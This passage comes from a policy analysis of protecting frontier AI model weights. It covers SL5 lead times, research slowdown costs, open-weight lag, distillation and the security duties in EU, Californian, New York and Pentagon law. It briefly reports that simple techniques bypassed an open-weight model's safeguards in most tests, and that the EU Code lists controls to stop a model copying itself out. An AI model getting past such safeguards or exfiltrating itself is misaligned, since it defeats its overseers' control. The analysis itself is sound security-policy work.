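Developers can't meet the draft standard's requirements for chips and buildings at short notice. Security features have to go into a chip before tapeout, when its designers send the finished design to the factory. A developer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Shielding and filtered power belong in the original plans for a building, because adding them afterwards could mean reopening walls, floors and ceilings.

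The organisation also needs time to set up vetting and continuous monitoring, work out what employment and privacy law allows, and possibly reach an agreement with the government. If that agreement needed a new law, the organisation could not control the timetable.

The SL5 Task Force allows six months between a decision and working SL5 protection, starting from 2028 or 2029, but that covers only the last step. A developer that wanted SL5 running by the end of 2028 would have to decide by the middle of that year. By then it would already need suitable buildings, chips and staff, as well as most of the controls from existing high-security standards. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available soon enough.

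RAND (2024) advises companies to work toward one security level at a time, unless they need to reach several within a few years. In that case, it advises them to identify the slowest measures from the higher levels and start on them while they finish the lower levels.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a longer time estimate for the research behind SL5. The main estimates compare as follows.

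| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres | Nevo, 2025 | Judgement, with no breakdown |
| Two to three years for a national programme | Nevo, 2025 | Planning period |
| One to two years for the infrastructure | Thiergart, May 2025 | When it needs to be ready |
| SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 and active within six months of a decision | Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Target |
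| Possibly five years of research and development | *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Judgement |

None of these estimates comes from building an SL5 system. The shortest is Thiergart's estimate of how soon the world will need the infrastructure, which isn't evidence that anyone can build it that fast. Even the longest, five years from RAND's 2024 report, gives a date of 2029, which is compatible with the later end of the Task Force's target.

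### How much research would slow down

RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of the benefits and costs of the SL4 and SL5 measures that slow collaboration. Thiergart thinks the strict division of information usual in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Mehta says the isolation, supplier controls and access limits that Brianna Rosen recommends could also slow model development.

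Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that states will steal AI systems regardless, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worth it. He considers this view reasonable but thinks that protecting weights is sometimes worthwhile.

How much security rules slow research depends heavily on how much of the research needs the weights. If 20% of a company's research needs them, and new rules make only that part take twice as long, the research takes 20% longer overall and the company completes ten months' worth in a year. If restricted interfaces, like those RAND proposes for SL3, let most of the affected researchers work normally, so that only 5% of the research still takes twice as long, the company loses about two and a half weeks a year instead of two months.

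The computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, a developer whose methods are two months behind needs about 19% more computing power to get the same result (2^(2/8) ≈ 1.19). For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, that is roughly an extra $1.9 billion a year. A delay of two and a half weeks would cost about $500 million, so in this example good interfaces would save about $1.4 billion a year, or about 28 times the cost of the SL4 security team.

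The delay also accumulates, so a company that loses two months every year is six months behind after three years and needs 68% more computing power to catch up. This estimate is probably too high for a company that can learn from other developers' published methods, and too low if methods now improve faster than before 2023. Anthropic built prototype isolated environments partly to measure how much isolation slows its work, and those measurements could replace some of these assumptions with evidence.

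Limits on serving customers are a separate cost. If a model could earn $500 million a month, keeping it off the market for six months would cost $3 billion in sales. The developer could recover part of this by using the spare chips for research. But if the company depends on sales to pay for its next model, the lost income could also slow research.

### One developer pays while its rivals do not

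A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but it doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose better security would reduce the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The improvement would be worth $1 billion a year to the developer and $11 billion to society. If it cost $2 billion a year, a company considering only its own interests wouldn't buy it.

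Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows its research for the sake of security may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers may hold back on security if they believe their rivals aren't investing in it. It also gives the opposing case, that leading developers have plenty of money and expertise, want to protect their property and reputations, and have already published security commitments.

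Common requirements would help because each company could accept the cost knowing that its competitors faced it too. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, health records and payment cards. Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and the industry's own standards body asked for legal powers to enforce them and received those powers in 2005. The payment card industry set common rules without government enforcement. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the best security because too little information about companies' performance was public.

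Public funding and shared research would reduce the cost. Under Nevo's plan, the government would pay for research that several developers could use, and they would share lessons from the same pilot sites. It could also license its own anti-tamper technology to chip makers, although it has been reluctant to share some of it. Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach a certain security level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards could be worth a lot to companies building data centres, but exemptions would shift some of the cost to whoever the regulations protect.

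The SL5 Task Force says that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive will require unprecedented coordination between AI companies, data-centre providers and governments. A shared design would save developers from each solving the same problems. It could also give them all the same weakness, so they would still need different suppliers for some critical parts.

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could favour large companies, because small ones would find them harder to afford. Of their four options, government-enforced standards would provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. Voluntary cooperation would impose almost no burden but would improve security only in limited areas. Requirements that apply only to the most dangerous models would spare most small companies, but not any that build such models.

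The other main objection is that stricter security could let foreign competitors, such as those in China, catch up. Whether it would depends on how likely theft is without the added security. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and stricter security would slow it by two months over the next year, leaving it ten months ahead. A theft would erase the lead if the thief had enough chips to use the model. Perfect security would then give the developer a larger expected lead if the chance of theft without it were above one in six. With imperfect security, the chance would have to be higher to justify the same delay.

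## Which capabilities need which level, and how early to start

A developer has to decide whether its model needs a high security level before paying for one. But RAND wrote in 2024 that its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their scale for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

### Matching a capability to a level

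The right level depends on how much harm a thief could do with the model, who would want it badly enough to steal it, and how soon the thief could get an equivalent some other way. A rough formula connects these:

harm avoided = reduction in the chance of theft × harm per month × months until an equivalent is available

Suppose better security cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points, and a thief could do $2 billion of harm a month. The security prevents $800 million of harm on average if an equivalent model is four months away, and $2.4 billion if it is a year away. The formula suits steady harms such as fraud better than a single catastrophe, which a thief could cause in the first month.

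A model that helps people without specialist training make a known biological weapon would be of little use to a state with its own laboratories, but a terrorist group could gain a lot from it. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class as crime syndicates, so SL3 is the natural minimum. Novel weapons are a harder case. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic worried about moderately resourced teams with expert help, and about damage far beyond that of COVID-19. When the damage could be that great, even a small chance that a state steals the model and then loses control of its copy could justify SL4.

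A model that can carry out cyberattacks would be useful to criminals and states. States already have skilled hackers, but a stolen model would let them attack many more targets at once. That makes ordinary state operations a realistic threat to the weights, which suggests the model needs SL4 protection.

These matches are judgements, and developers have often chosen lower levels. For example, Google DeepMind recommends at least SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

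### Why automated AI research points to SL5

Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to acquire a model that can automate AI research, or to stop their rivals from having one. One reason, according to Anthropic's February report, is that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power between nations even if people stayed in control of the AI, and that automating AI research in particular could create many further risks.

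The lead from such a model could also grow. If automated researchers tripled a developer's pace, and an equivalent model became available to everyone four months later, the developer would by then have done research that would previously have taken a year. A thief who took the weights on the first day and had as much computing power could have done the same. The theft would therefore be worth up to a year of ordinary progress, three times the four-month lag.

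This argument has two weak points. First, a thief with few chips could run only a few automated researchers, so the threat comes mainly from states and very large companies. Second, automation might not triple anyone's pace if progress depends more on computing power for experiments than on the number of researchers. The case for using SL5 to keep weights from a state is strong if that state has plenty of chips, but much weaker otherwise.

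It is also unclear how close developers are to automating research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models' ability to do automated research was showing signs of acceleration, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

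### The argument that theft buys little time

Many capable models are free to download, so a thief who waits a few months may not need to steal one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied this reasoning to restrictions on who may use Anthropic's Mythos. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful offensive abilities from people who would misuse them.

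The same reasoning applies to theft, and more strongly, because security takes money and can slow research. If an open-weight equivalent arrives in four months, security that slows research by two months uses up half the lead it protects. A developer might do better to spend the money on defences against misuse, which it will need anyway once the open model appears.

The strength of this point depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time between each open-weight release and the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on a general index. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached its score. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93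 days. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. It also reports that open models are improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such short trends are a poor basis for forecasts, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology.

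The choice of index matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the model scored 55 on another index from the testing firm Raschka used. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5.1, the model from which Raschka counts the 64 days.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on tests that are closer to dangerous abilities or harder to prepare for. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private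 tests are probably the better guide. Six months is a more sensible assumption for security planning than two or three.

### What a few months are worth

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tasks, but about five months after announcing it, Anthropic acknowledged that similarly capable models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. A criminal who wants these abilities now has little reason to steal Mythos Preview.

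That supports Uren's argument, but Anthropic's partners used the months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An early theft would have given attackers the same ability before the partners had done this work. A delay is therefore much more useful when defenders have a specific job to finish in that time.

The lag also depends on companies continuing to give away their best models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A developer that relies on open models to make theft pointless depends on decisions by its rivals and governments, which could change faster than anyone can build a secure data centre.

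### Models that stay inside the company

All these estimates are based on public models, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company uses a model internally for five months before release, and an open equivalent appears four months after release, a thief who steals the model on the first day of internal use has it nine months before the open equivalent appears.

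Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's staff used Model 2, the unreleased model in the August report, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios reported that it was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, although the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A model only slightly better than the public frontier may lose its advantage within months even if it stays secret, but one that could automate research might keep its advantage because its owner could use it to stay ahead. The company would also probably use such a model internally before selling it, so the argument from open-weight models is weakest for the models that people propose SL5 to protect.

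### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival can also train on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about this, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They said Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

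The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The error doesn't refute the advisory's general finding, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

Distillation is cheap compared with a state's hacking operations. Willison's price comparison implies that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. At that price, ten billion tokens cost $200,000, a fiftieth of RAND's maximum budget for an ordinary state operation. The buyer still has to pay to train a model on them, but distillation is an attractive alternative to stealing the weights of a model already on sale.

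Guarding the weights does almost nothing to prevent distillation. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how many answers one login can request, but the agencies describe companies that spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. The agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other and with cloud platforms.

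Stolen weights are still worth more than a collection of the model's answers. The thief gets the whole model at once, including knowledge the model would refuse to share with customers. A company that distills a model learns only from the answers to its own questions, and needs its own chips, engineers and base model. It also can't distill a model that nobody outside the developer can use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

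The open-weight lag already includes the effect of distillation, because Moonshot and Z.ai were distilling American models while they built the open models in these comparisons. Discounting the value of security for both the lag and distillation would therefore count distillation twice. If developers block distillation, the lag may grow, which would increase the reward for stealing weights.

### When the work has to begin

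The latest safe starting date is the date the capability arrives minus the time needed to build the protection. If a developer expects a capability in 18 months and the security level it requires takes 36 months to build, work should have begun 18 months ago. If work starts today, the model will lack adequate protection for its first 18 months unless the developer delays the model.

Sella Nevo's two-year warning, given to VentureBeat in December 2023, was too short for a 36-month project. A project begun that day would have finished in December 2026, a year late.

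Nobody knows exactly when a capability will arrive, and this uncertainty usually strengthens the case for starting early. The table lists four equally likely arrival dates, with an assumed build time of 36 months.

| Capability arrives in | Work should begin | Months without protection if work begins today | If work begins in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months ago | 24 | 36 |
| 18 months | 18 months ago | 18 | 30 |
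| 36 months | Today | 0 | 12 |
| 60 months | In 24 months | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 10.5 | 19.5 |

The average exposure is 10.5 months. A planner who used only the average arrival date, 31.5 months away, would expect to be 4.5 months late, because that calculation lets finishing two years early in one case offset finishing two years late in another. Waiting a year to start adds nine months to the average exposure, and so does a build that overruns by a year.

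Starting early wastes money if the capability arrives late or never. The developer can limit the loss by starting with slow but fairly cheap work, such as design, and postponing most of the construction.

SL5 may not be ready in time. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 allows roughly three to five years of preparation from its founding. If Dario Amodei's January 2026 estimate is right, automated AI research will arrive by January 2028, at or before the start of that target period.

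A developer also can't count on noticing when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. RAND suggests applying strong protection by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them.

### Secure before training, before use, or only when rivals do

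The strictest policy is to have the required security in place before training begins. Anthropic's former promise to pause training and OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models both come close to this. The main argument for it is that a thief can steal a valuable checkpoint before training ends. Its weakness is that the developer has to predict what a model will be able to do. In the 18-month example, the policy would delay training by at least 18 months, perhaps for a model that turned out not to need the protection.

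A developer could instead train first and secure the model before anyone uses it. The emergency hosting in Nevo's plan for a national SL5 programme would support part of this policy. The developer would pay only to protect models shown to need protection, but copies from training would stay exposed until then. The Task Force's six-month activation period is also longer than the average open-weight lag, so a finished model could be obsolete before the developer was allowed to use it. The policy is realistic only if activation begins during training.

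The third policy is to accept the gap as long as rivals have it too. Anthropic has defended a version of this since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its risk reports distinguish between the risk its models add to that posed by other developers' systems and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. It argues that the benefits to society of continuing development outweigh the harms, partly because a leading position lets it make safety practices workable and inform the public. OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards follows similar reasoning.

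The argument has some merit when developers have models of similar ability. If three developers each have an independent 20% chance of losing such a model, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 49%. Perfect security at one developer lowers that chance only to 36%, and the reduction is smaller if the thief then tries harder elsewhere. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer whose unreleased model is well ahead of all others, because a thief couldn't get much the same thing from a rival. That developer's own security determines almost the whole risk. If the model can automate AI research, the developer should at least secure it before using it internally, even if no rival does the same.

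## Security levels in law, contracts and technical standards

As of December 2026, none of the main American or European laws on frontier AI requires a developer to reach a RAND security level. Their security requirements range from describing existing practices to following a list of controls.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Duty for weights | Level or attacker | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
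| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU; the Code binds only its signatories | "Adequate" security; under the Code, a stated goal and listed controls | The developer names its own attackers | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow security practices | Neither | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
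| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers, if the model has a link to New York | Publish and follow security practices "in detail" | Neither | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| US defence authorisation act, section 1513 | Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Follow a framework that the Pentagon must write | Top tier "similar" to national security systems | The Pentagon | None of its own; ordinary contract remedies |
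| US export rule of January 2025, withdrawn | Exporters of weights, and approved foreign data centres | A licence, and security controls at approved sites | A federal control standard, no attacker | The Commerce Department | $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful breach |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their infrastructure, but doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, supplies the detail. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still satisfy the act in some other way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety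 and security chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and future capabilities.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, apparently set a fixed minimum instead. The evidence is a METR template for developers' safety frameworks that called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3". A later template, METR (2025), draws on the final Code and mentions an older version based on the third draft.

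Now that the Code has dropped SL3, a developer whose model a foreign government obviously wants should arguably name states in its security goal, which SL3 would not have required. But the developer decides which attackers it expects and which insiders count. After May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered threats from employees without access to the weights but excluded those with access. The Code refers only to "insider threats", so a developer could argue that this is enough. RAND's definition of SL3 does not leave room for that argument.

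The Code also lists controls, including:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- output rate limits on software that can reach the weights
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface
- background checks, and periodic tests of employees' integrity
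- isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out

The Code's controls span several levels of RAND's scale, with encryption at SL2, restricted interfaces at SL3 and integrity tests at SL4. The Code gives no figure for the output limit or the number of people with access, so a signatory could adopt both controls in a form too weak to stop an insider. Signatories may also replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, and they must use confidential computing and frequent attack tests only "as appropriate".

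The Code exempts a model if at least one model with freely downloadable weights is more capable. The reasoning is that nobody needs to steal a model if they can download a better one, but the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on cyber tasks than on general tests, so a closed model could be less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but better at hacking.

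Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its controls and how they meet the goal. It can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. It must also explain how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's weights report as an example, so RAND's levels remain in the final Code as a point of comparison. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these parts of the act since August 2026.

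### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't define "unreleased". The most natural reading is weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include those of a closed model already on sale.

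The developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with poor security can therefore comply by describing its security accurately. Developers can redact details to protect their cybersecurity if they explain in general terms what they removed and why.

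SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days. If a spy agency copied a model to speed up its own country's research, the theft would injure nobody, so the developer would not have to report it under SB 53. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also includes thefts that cause property damage or loss.

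Whistleblowers matter because SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections. An employee responsible for managing these risks can tell the Attorney General that the company isn't following its published framework, and the law bars the company from retaliating. The $1 million penalty is small for a leading developer. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to about $600 million.

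New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is close to California's law. It has the same clause on weights, and a theft must likewise be reported only if it results in death or injury. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

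The 2025 bill had been much stricter when legislators introduced it. Under the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, developers would have had to:

- describe protections that reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors"
- report a theft of weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt
- hire an outside auditor every year
- write their commitments in enough detail for a third party to check them

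The maximum fine was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion would face a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a repeat.

New York could still set a security standard by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, and that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. California has no comparable route. A state department there will recommend updates each year, but only to the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers.

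New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. This has some security value because RAND treats leverage over a company as one way a nation-state might gain access to its weights. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but the threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50%, which usually no investor will meet.

### Pentagon contracts

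The most demanding language is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Its provision on contractors, given in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then put that framework into the department's contract rules. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and give priority to the most capable systems because they interest attackers most.

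The strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the legal term for government systems for purposes such as intelligence and military command. That probably falls between SL4 and SL5, since the draft SL5 standard also starts from government rules for classified systems. The section covers source code, training data and methods as well as weights, so it is broader than RAND's 2024 scale.

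The section has three weaknesses. The Secretary must weigh security against any slowdown in AI development, which gives an official who wants lighter rules a legal basis for them. The section sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only for a progress report to Congress by mid-June 2026. It also applies only to systems the Pentagon acquires. If a developer sold the department last year's model and kept its best one for internal research, the section would not protect the weights most worth stealing.

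It is also uncertain how compliance will be checked. The framework is supposed to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for assessing contractors (Mondaq, *CMMC for AI*). In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase because of the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). That phase would have made outside assessments much more common from 10 November. A task force is reviewing the programme, and self-assessments continue (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).

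A companion provision, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It calls for a department-wide policy on threats such as model extraction and tampering, but puts no direct duty on developers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October 2026, senators from both parties proposed further reporting duties for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

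### The export rule that never took effect

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time put export controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like the EU's Code, it excluded any weaker than the best open-weight model. Foreign data centres seeking approval to receive large numbers of American chips had to accept security conditions based partly on FedRAMP High, the cloud standard that RAND uses at SL4.

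This kind of rule has more force than a disclosure law, because a company that can't show adequate security doesn't get the chips. But the rule would have done little to protect weights stored in the United States, where the largest American developers keep many of their copies. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

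### Turning a level into something an auditor can check

RAND defines SL3 as the level at which a system can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders. An auditor can't verify that with a checklist. Technical standards partly solve this problem by turning an aim into controls with specific settings.

Many entries in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls are partly blank. An overlay selects entries from the catalogue and fills in the blanks for a particular use. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format for the draft SL5 standard partly because organisations that already use the catalogue can see exactly what they would have to add. The draft's requirement for two people to approve critical operations involving covered models shows how the conversion works:

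1. The threat is a custodian whom a foreign state has bribed, or an intruder using that custodian's account.
2. The catalogue has a control called dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve certain actions. It leaves the list of actions blank.
3. The overlay fills in the blank with critical operations involving covered models, which would presumably include copying the weights.
4. An auditor reads the policy, interviews the staff and tries to copy a test file with only one approval. If the copy succeeds, the control has failed.

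The draft requires a physical limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave but gives no figure, so an auditor could confirm that a limit exists without knowing whether it is low enough. Passing every check would show that the controls work as written, but whether they would stop the attacker in step 1 would still depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

In August 2025, NIST began work on its own overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. NIST doesn't inspect or fine companies, and its overlays are voluntary for private companies unless a law or contract makes them binding. Section 1513 could do so, because it directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series.

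European standards are further from RAND's levels. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems in general, which cover a system's life from design to disposal but don't grade defences by attacker. The European Commission has asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for cybersecurity standards under the AI Act. Those mainly concern high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. The makers of these products worry more about someone manipulating the system than about a state copying it. A frontier developer could follow all of these standards and still not know which attackers it could stop.

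### What each design lets a developer avoid

If a developer lets 300 researchers copy the weights of its best model, it exceeds the limit of 20 in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Whether it has broken a rule depends on how the rule works.

Under a disclosure law like SB 53, a company that gives 300 staff access to its model weights can comply by stating that it limits access to staff who need it, as long as all 300 do. It doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. The law also gives the company a reason to be vague, because breaking its own framework is a violation. A rival that promised to limit access to 20 people and let the number rise to 25 would be breaking the law, despite having far better security.

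A duty to defend against a named attacker is harder to satisfy. If 300 insiders can take the model, the company would have to explain how it expects to stop them, and a competent regulator wouldn't accept trust in staff as an answer. The developer can skip any particular measure under this design, which is useful when a better one becomes available. But if the developer also chooses the attacker, it can exclude the difficult cases. A violation would also be hard to prove, because RAND's definitions require only that a system would likely stop the attacker, so even a successful theft wouldn't prove that the company had fallen below its level.

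If a list of controls capped the number of accounts at 20, an auditor could quickly count them and fail a company that had more. But the company could then cut the number to 20 and pass the audit while leaving one administrator in charge of both security layers. By complying with the list, the company avoids responsibility for whether its security works. Lists also become outdated, as RAND's 2024 benchmarks already have.

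The EU's Code combines all three approaches, since signatories name attackers, adopt listed controls and report to a regulator. Its weakness is that it lets the developer decide both which attackers to name and which settings to use. It would be better for the rules to specify the attackers and leave the choice of controls mostly to the developer, provided that outsiders regularly test the system by attacking it and the regulator sees the results.

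### Whether to fix levels in law now

The economic argument for a legal minimum is that it lets each company pay for security without being at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. Disclosure requirements can't do this because they still allow every company to keep its security as weak as that of its least secure competitor.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. It also objects that SB 53 is hard to update. This matters for protecting weights because attackers are improving quickly.

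A legal deadline would also help with lead times. A developer is more likely to order chips and buildings for the upper security levels early if it knows it will need them by a certain year.

One argument against writing RAND's levels into law is that RAND didn't design them as a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. A statute that copied those benchmarks would turn a disputed estimate into a legal duty, and legislators might take years to correct it. The lack of suitable chips is another obstacle, since accelerators on the market in March 2026 still didn't have the protection against physical attack that SL4 calls for. CMMC is also a warning, because the Pentagon suspended its next phase despite having a mature list of controls and a network of assessors.

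These objections are much weaker for SL3 than for the levels above it. The experts disagreed mostly over the details of SL3. Outside estimates already put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. Five attempted thefts, each on the budget of a crime syndicate, would cost about $5 million. A regulator could reasonably require SL3 for the most capable models within a year or two, using RAND's definition of the attackers and an outside test, and revise the list of controls annually. Smaller developers would find this harder, so the requirement should depend on what a model can do and exempt models that are little more capable than those anyone can download.

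At present, it makes more sense for the law to require developers to prepare for SL4 and SL5 than to meet them. A law could require developers to publish the date by which they expect to need each level, and to show a regulator that they have begun the slow work on buildings, chips and vetting. The regulator would need to be national or have a national agency's help. New York's financial regulator, for example, can write cybersecurity rules, but it can't grant clearances or tell a developer which foreign agency is trying to break into its systems.
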